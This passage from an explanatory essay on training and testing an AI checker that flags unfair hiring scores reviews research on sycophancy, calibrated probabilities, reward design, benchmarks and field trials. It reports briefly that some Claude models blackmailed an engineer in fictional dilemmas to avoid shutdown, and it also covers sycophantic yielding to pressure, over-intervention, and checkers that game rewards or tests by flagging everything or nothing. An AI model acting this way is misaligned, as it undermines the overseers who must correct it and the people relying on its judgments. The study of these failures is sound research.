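Training the model only to resist made it worse at both resisting and accepting valid corrections, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The same training made the smaller models better at resisting, but they too rejected most valid corrections.

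After balanced training, whether a model changed its answer depended almost entirely on how plausible it rated its own answer and the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. That would help a checker facing a confident manager. But a manager who claims that mothers returning to work make worse analysts may still persuade a checker that rates the claim as plausible.

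Later work supports training models both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, put models through three rounds of persuasion on questions about general knowledge and safety. GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 56% to 27% under misleading arguments. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on examples of refuting misleading arguments and accepting valid ones. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading arguments rose from 4% to 77%, and it remained open to correction.

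Beigi and colleagues instead rewarded each step of reasoning that made a model more certain of the right answer. Their models accepted 65–80% of valid corrections. When users asserted a wrong answer, the models answered correctly 43–50% of the time, roughly twice as often as after training on Wei's data.

All three projects relied on questions with known answers, such as who scored in the 1966 World Cup final. An argument can be labeled as misleading in the training data only if somebody knows the right answer, and that is rarely the case when a manager is arguing about someone like applicant 143.

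### Rewarding honest probabilities

A checker can report the probability that a score is unfair instead of agreeing or disagreeing with it. Developers can train it to report this probability honestly by penalising the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the score is unfair and 0 if it is fair.

Suppose the true chance that a score is unfair is 0.3. If the checker reports 0.3, its expected loss is

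0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

If it reports 0.9 to sound more decisive, its expected loss is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57.

In general, if the true chance is p and the checker reports q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The checker can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so the checker always does best by reporting honestly. Many other penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the square, the expected loss in this example would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the checker would do best by reporting 0.

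If the checker honestly reports its probability estimate, the employer can also change the threshold for objecting without retraining the model.

Rewarding only the decision to flag is riskier. The table compares three checkers on the same 200 scores, 28 of which are unfair. Each checker loses 4 points for missing an unfair score and 1 point for a false alarm. The selective checker flags 40 scores, 24 of them correctly.

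| What the training penalises | Loss from flagging everything | Loss from flagging selectively | Loss from flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bias only | 0 | 16 | 112 |
| False alarms only | 172 | 16 | 0 |
| Both | 172 | 32 | 112 |

If training penalises only missed bias, a checker can get a perfect result by flagging all 200 scores. An employer worried about lawsuits could easily design such a reward, since a missed case may end up in court while a false alarm only wastes a manager's time. If training penalises only false alarms, the checker can get a perfect result by flagging nothing. The selective checker does best only when training penalises both mistakes. A checker that reports probabilities also needs to be penalised for errors on both fair and unfair cases, because if only the unfair ones counted, it would learn to report 1 every time.

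A developer who still wants to use human ratings could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 30%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia showed mathematically that such a penalty is the smallest change that prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test it. The developer would also need to know which of the manager's claims are false. Trying to remove the preference from inside a reward model has had mixed results. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), this made one reward model give in to wrong suggestions less often on general-knowledge questions (down from 50% to 36%) but more often on maths (up from 76% to 89%).

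### Training that carries over to new situations

A checker trained on thousands of files like applicant 143's may learn to object only when a woman has a gap. It could then pass a test on similar files but miss a lender who turns down older borrowers.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misconduct in testing fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

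However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that used other situations. The researchers warn that such training can be risky because it hides a problem from the test without solving it.

Training material less similar to the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of cases like the test, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. The quality of Claude's replies was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misconduct rate was 19%.

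For a bias-checker, similar material might be conversations in which a teacher asks whether a late-work policy is fair, or a loan officer asks how to treat irregular income. The replies would explain what justifies treating people differently. It is unknown whether training on these conversations would produce better flags on job applications. A bias-checker must also often judge cases where reasonable people disagree, whereas blackmail is plainly wrong.

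### Training a model to act as it says it would

An employer would also like to know in advance when the checker will object. It could ask the checker, but a model's description of its own behaviour may be wrong. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making the two match. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request of that type. A judge scores whether the description fits the response, and training rewards a better fit. The researchers can adjust the description, the behaviour or both.

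Adjusting the descriptions raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Adjusting the behaviour reduced failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones.

The method also worked for probabilities. The researchers trained models to imitate coins with hidden biases. The models produced heads in roughly the right proportion but could not state that proportion accurately. The researchers then rewarded the models for stating probabilities that predicted their own flips. On coins left out of this training, the match between the stated probabilities and the flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

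A checker trained this way might state, "I object when someone with a similar record scored at least two points higher and nothing in the file explains it." The company could approve or change that rule, and further training would teach the checker to follow it. But a checker can follow an unfair rule consistently. For example, one that says it ignores age, and does ignore it, would pass this training while missing every unfair score given to an older applicant.

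### Who decides which cases are unfair

None of these experiments trained a model to flag unfairness in a person's decisions. Most used trivia, exam questions or requests that a model should refuse, where the right response is known or fairly clear. They therefore didn't test whether a model that learned to accept corrections about football would also accept a good explanation of applicant 143's score, or reject a bad one.

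Labelling the training cases may be the hardest part. Managers know their own files best, but they have an interest in calling their own scores fair. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but it is another reason to have someone other than the manager label the flags.

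Independent reviewers will also disagree. Suppose two of five reviewers call applicant 143's score unfair. A majority vote would label it fair and discard the disagreement. Training on all five labels with squared error would teach the checker to report 0.4, a reasonable estimate of how often such reviewers would call the score unfair. But that number doesn't show why they disagree. The reviewers might be unsure whether the job needs a licence, which a phone call could settle. Or they might agree on every fact and disagree about whether it is unfair to use a rule that makes women lose more interviews than men, in which case more evidence about her file wouldn't help.

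The choice of reviewers also affects the number. A panel of managers might give 0.2 to a file that a panel of people returning from parental leave would give 0.7. Pres and colleagues addressed a related problem by averaging the verdicts of judges with conflicting ethical views, but a language model played all the judges. If the company averaged the verdicts of real reviewers, it would still have to decide whom to include.

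The company could reduce disagreement among reviewers by writing its policy first, then asking them only whether a score breaks it. The checker would then learn the company's idea of fairness, including anything the policy gets wrong. If the policy left out disparate impact, the checker would learn to ignore it.

Invented cases avoid some of this difficulty. A developer can create a manager who deducts two points from women with employment gaps and none from men with similar gaps, so the developer knows the correct label from the start. The developer can then add noise, good reasons for a decision that are missing from the file, and managers who favour women. Real prejudice is probably less regular than anything a developer would invent, and nobody has measured how well a checker trained on invented cases would recognise it.

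## Testing whether a model's objections are calibrated

A checker's objections are calibrated if they are as frequent and as firm as the evidence warrants. An employer can test this before any manager uses the checker by giving it invented cases whose writers decided in advance which scores are unfair.

### Building the test

Each test case should have an unfair version and a fair one. In the unfair version of applicant 143's file, the manager gives her a 5 and gives 7s to men with the same record and gap. The fair version adds that the job requires a current licence, which the men have and she doesn't. The checker should object to the unfair version and stay silent about the fair one. The two versions should appear in separate conversations, among unrelated files, because models often detect a fairness test when near-identical applications appear together. As with training pairs, the manager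 should sometimes mark down men or older applicants instead of women.

The cases also need evidence of different strengths. Suppose 5% of scores are unfair, and a man with a matching record but a higher score is three times as likely to turn up when a score is unfair as when it is fair. The odds that a score is unfair then start at 5 to 95, and each such man triples them.

| Matching men with higher scores | Chance that the score is unfair | Best response |
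|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Silence |
| 1 | 14% | Question |
| 2 | 32% | Objection |
| 3 | 59% | Objection |
| 4 | 81% | Objection, then escalation if the manager gives no reason |

The responses follow the earlier thresholds of 0.2 for an objection and 0.6 for an escalation. The arithmetic assumes that each man's score is separate evidence. If the manager scored all four men in the same hour while feeling generous, the scores are weaker evidence.

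*Resist and Update* (2026) describes a benchmark built this way, in which the strength of every clue is known and the right probability can be calculated exactly. Each case also states how reliable the user is, so the same disagreement counts as evidence in one version and only as pressure in another. If a manager says "trust me, it's fair", the checker should move somewhat toward the manager's view if the case states that this manager's unexplained scores usually survive review, but not if they survive no more often than chance.

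The employer should also compare the checker's flag rates across groups of applicants. *AgentFairBench* corrects a common mistake in such comparisons, which is to judge the gap between the highest and lowest group rates against the gap between two runs of the same test. With six groups, random noise alone would make the first gap about 2.25 times as large as the second.

### Two checkers on one test

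Suppose two checkers take a test with 100 unfair cases and 100 fair ones. Checker A flags 90 of the unfair cases and 40 of the fair ones. Checker B flags 70 of the unfair cases and 5 of the fair ones. If a correct flag gains 4 points and a false one loses 1, as before, A scores 320 points and B scores 275.

But half the cases in the test are unfair, and in a real company the share may be 5%. Out of 1,000 decisions, 50 would then be unfair and 950 fair. A would raise 45 correct flags and 380 false ones, for a score of −200. B would raise 35 correct flags and about 48 false ones, for a score of about +92. Although A won the test, its negative score here means the company would be better off with no checker than with A.

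| Share of decisions that are unfair | A's points per 1,000 decisions | B's points per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −200 | +92 |
| 14% | +160 | +349 |
| 30% | +800 | +805 |
| 50% | +1,600 | +1,375 |

A does more good than harm only if at least 10% of decisions are unfair, and it becomes better than B when just over 30% are. To choose between them, the employer needs to estimate how many of its own decisions are unfair, which it can do by having independent reviewers rescore a random sample of past decisions.

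The test also needs plenty of fair cases. If B flags 5 of 100 fair cases, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 11%, or 16 to 107 false flags per 1,000 decisions. If it flags 50 of 1,000 fair cases, the range narrows to 3.7%–6.5%.

A checker that reports probabilities needs a similar adjustment. If 5% of scores are unfair at the company but half are unfair in the test, the odds of unfairness are 19 times higher in the test. The probabilities from a checker calibrated for the company would therefore look far too low, because 95% of the test cases it rated as 50% likely to be unfair would turn out to be unfair. The tester can correct for this by giving each fair case 19 times the weight of an unfair one.

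### Pressure and new facts

The next part of the test covers how the checker responds when the manager replies to its objection. The employer needs to know how often the checker drops a sound objection because the manager is annoyed or senior, and how often it drops a mistaken one because the manager has supplied new facts. A checker that never backs down would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

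*BeliefScope* (2026) points out that earlier sycophancy tests usually varied the pressure without separately varying the evidence, so their results don't show which one changed the model's answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses four conditions: no pressure or new information, pressure alone, new information alone, and both together. The fourth is the most informative when the pressure and the information favor different answers. Suppose the checker rates applicant 143 a 7, the manager angrily insists on a 5, and a newly arrived reference supports an 8. A checker that stays at 7 is stubborn, one that moves to 5 is sycophantic, and one that moves to 8 has used the evidence.

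*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) presents the same evidence in two ways, once as a reference note and once as the user's own claim. The comparison matters for a bias-checker because most new facts will come from the manager. If the checker accepts that the job needs a licence when this appears in the job description, but not when the manager mentions it, it has learned to give the manager's evidence too little weight.

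*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) combines the two measures in a selectivity score, which is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when a user suggests the right one, minus the share of right answers that it abandons when a user suggests a wrong one. The table gives some of the paper's results on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Selectivity |
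|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | −14.1 |

These models are old or small, but they show why a tester needs both columns. GPT-4o-mini would rank first if the test counted only abandoned answers, even though it rejected most valid corrections. Counting only corrections would put SmolLM3-3B first, which did whatever the user suggested. Seniority can matter too, as Gemma3-4B abandoned right answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the user cited an authority than when the user only expressed doubt.

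A bare "are you sure?" can help or hurt, depending on how often the checker was right to begin with. According to Lee, challenging a model raises its accuracy only when its initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. If a checker drops 30% of its mistaken objections and 10% of its sound ones, the break-even point is 75%. If 24 of its 40 objections are sound, a challenge removes about five mistaken objections and two sound ones. If 34 of the 40 are sound, it removes about two mistaken ones and three sound ones, so the manager would do better not to ask.

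### How current models respond to pressure

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing the model over five messages. In one example, a team lead wants a complaint to state that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of this. The model should keep its position if the team lead merely insists or cites seniority, but change its view if a verified message shows that the colleague did it on purpose.

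On average, models gave way to unsupported pressure in 33% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, with rates from 14% to 46% depending on the model. The judge, another language model, never found that a model failed to update when it should have. That may partly be because the cases were easy, since Claude Opus 5 often ignored a trustworthy source in the experiment described earlier. Of the sycophantic failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that ends after one exchange would miss most of them.

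When instructed to put accuracy first, models gave way under pressure 5% of the time instead of 33%, but they also became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to what users had shared about their feelings or circumstances in 41.8% of the relevant conversations, up from 5.5% without the instruction. A prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth prevented most of this loss of warmth in four models, although the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules. An employer should measure tone too, because a manager who finds the checker dismissive may stop reading its objections.

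How much a model yields to pressure depends on how the user words it, which a single sycophancy score doesn't show. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 11 models to judge short moral stories and then replayed each conversation with different follow-up lines. In some, the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others, the user disputed the answer without offering one. How much a model yielded to the first kind of line barely predicted how much it yielded to the second. GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose more after the dispute (22 points) than after the opinion (13). Insults had less effect on the models than polite disputes did.

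Huang and Zhang measured each effect against a control in which the model answered again without pressure, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers were already split than on stories where it always gave the same verdict. Applicant 143's score is one of these split cases. A test made up of obvious cases of bias would make a checker look much firmer than it will be on the files where managers are most likely to argue.

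*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for fixing the content of the pushback and the number of turns. A company could avoid this by collecting real replies from its managers and using several versions of each.

### A keyword rule that beat eight models

Benchmarks of intervention measure whether a model speaks up when it should, and how strongly. In *HALO*, human annotators accepted 73% of the best model's responses and 30% of the worst's. 61% of rejections were because the model had acted too early or gone too far. Qwen3.8-27B never stayed silent when it should have helped, but it almost never stayed silent at all, and the annotators accepted only 55% of its responses. A bias-checker could likewise miss no cases of bias because it objects to almost every decision.

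*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tested ten models on when an AI agent should check with its user before acting. Each of its 156 short scenarios describes an instruction and a proposed action, such as deleting a file. The model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user could restore the deleted file.

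Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and the benchmark measures two kinds of error against their majority view. The models acted in 20–59% of the cases where the annotators would have stopped (under-intervention), and stopped in 19–29% of the cases where the annotators would have gone ahead (over-intervention). A bias-checker makes the equivalent errors when it misses an unfair score or objects to a fair one.

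Pochampally then wrote a crude keyword rule, after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high score need not reflect good judgment. The rule asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks permission if it contains one of 14 risky words, and otherwise acts. It matched the annotators' majority view 69.1% of the time, and only two of the ten models did better. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models responded to the change in 46–71% of them.

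A similar rule for hiring might object whenever a woman's file contains "gap" and the score is below 7. It could agree with reviewers most of the time without checking how men with gaps had scored. Testers should report how often a checker's response changes within matched pairs, as well as how often it is right. People should first check that each pair differs only in the intended way. In DelegationBench, 13 of the 24 pairs meant to vary the stakes or whether the action was reversible also changed something else.

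Asking the same question in a different format changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. All ten models also asked the user less often when carrying out a task themselves than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when carrying out the task. An employer should therefore have the checker work through a whole stack of applications with its real tools and count its objections, because asking it "Would you object to this score?" may give a very different answer.

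Three of the models in DelegationBench followed explicit written rules with 97–100% accuracy. A clear company policy on employment gaps might therefore improve a checker more than a better model would. But DelegationBench is about permission to act, and nobody has shown that its results apply to judgments of fairness.

### Scores for following a specification

Another kind of benchmark tests whether a model behaves as its developer says it should. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned published guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and had language models judge the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's guidelines 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 OpenAI's 74%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Google's 64%. These figures are averages over three judges, some harsher than others, so small differences between models mean little.

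OpenAI has since released its own test, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is at least 6. Pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often the situations arise. There are fewer than three prompts per point, and most describe simple, everyday requests. The scores also predate October's rewrite of the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

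Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications. Such reports would help an employer choose a model, but a model can follow the rules on sycophancy and still misjudge applicant 143's file. The testing method may be more useful than the scores. An employer could write two or three test cases for every clause of its own fairness policy, briefly note what counts as a correct response to each, and check the grader's judgments against replies that people have already labelled.

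### Why the test needs people

A checker can pass all the tests described so far and still fail to help a manager. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose.

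Some of the loss came from people leaving out important symptoms. Sometimes the model suggested a relevant condition but the person did not include it in their answer. Neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a bias-checker faces the same two risks. The manager may not mention the phone call to a referee, and may not recognise the one sound objection among several weak ones.

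The company has to test the checker and its managers together, and measure whether the managers rely on the checker appropriately. Tufano recommends three kinds of study for AI code reviewers: controlled experiments, replays of past discussions, and long field studies. A replay on last year's applications is cheap and harms nobody, but it can't show how managers would have responded to the checker's objections.

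### A field trial

A trial could work like this:

1. The checker reads every file and privately records whether it would flag the score.
2. For each flag, the software randomly decides whether to show it to the manager or hold it back.
3. Independent reviewers score all the flagged files and a random sample of the others, without seeing the manager's score or knowing whether a flag appeared.
4. Before invitations go out, the company corrects any score that the reviewers find unfair, so that no applicant loses an interview because the trial held back a flag.

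A manager who learns from the flags may also score other files differently, which would make the flags look less useful than they are. The company should therefore randomly choose some managers to see no flags.

The simplest result to measure is how many decisions change. If managers revise 55% of scores when a flag appears and 5% when the software withholds it, showing the flag raises the revision rate by 50 percentage points. But the changed decisions may not be better. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but made mistakes just as often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*,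 reviewed research on such tools and found they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

The freight company's main measure of quality would be the reviewers' verdicts, which show how many unfair scores the flags corrected and how many fair ones they made worse. A second measure, based on the bail trial, partly avoids the selective labels problem. A large employer could, for example, randomly split 2,000 applicants into two equal groups and show managers flags for only one group.

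| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants interviewed | 320 | 330 |
| Found suitable at interview | 240 | 256 |
| Found unsuitable at interview | 80 | 74 |

Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of suitable people, so interviewing 16 more of them means rejecting 16 fewer. The managers also interviewed six fewer unsuitable people, so the flags prevented 22 mistakes, even though nobody knows how many suitable applicants were rejected in either group. This method works only if the interviewers don't know which applicants had flags, and it treats the interviewers' judgments as correct even when they are prejudiced.

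The company should also check whether gaps between groups shrink. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the bail trial, sets out a way to test whether recommendations make human decisions fairer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that flags closed the freight company's gap between 28% and 36%, a trial would need roughly 1,070 men and 1,070 women in each arm, or about 4,300 applicants in total. It would need more if managers differed widely, so a small company would have to join a trial with others. A smaller gap would not prove that decisions were fairer, since managers could produce one by adding points to women's scores.

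Finally, the trial has to run long enough to see whether managers keep paying attention. The acceptance rate could fall because they have stopped, or because they have learned from the checker and leave it only marginal cases to flag. The company should instead track how often managers act on flags that the reviewers consider sound, and how often they override the others, comparing the first month with the sixth. It should watch for harm throughout, as the researchers in Philadelphia did, with a rule agreed in advance for stopping early.
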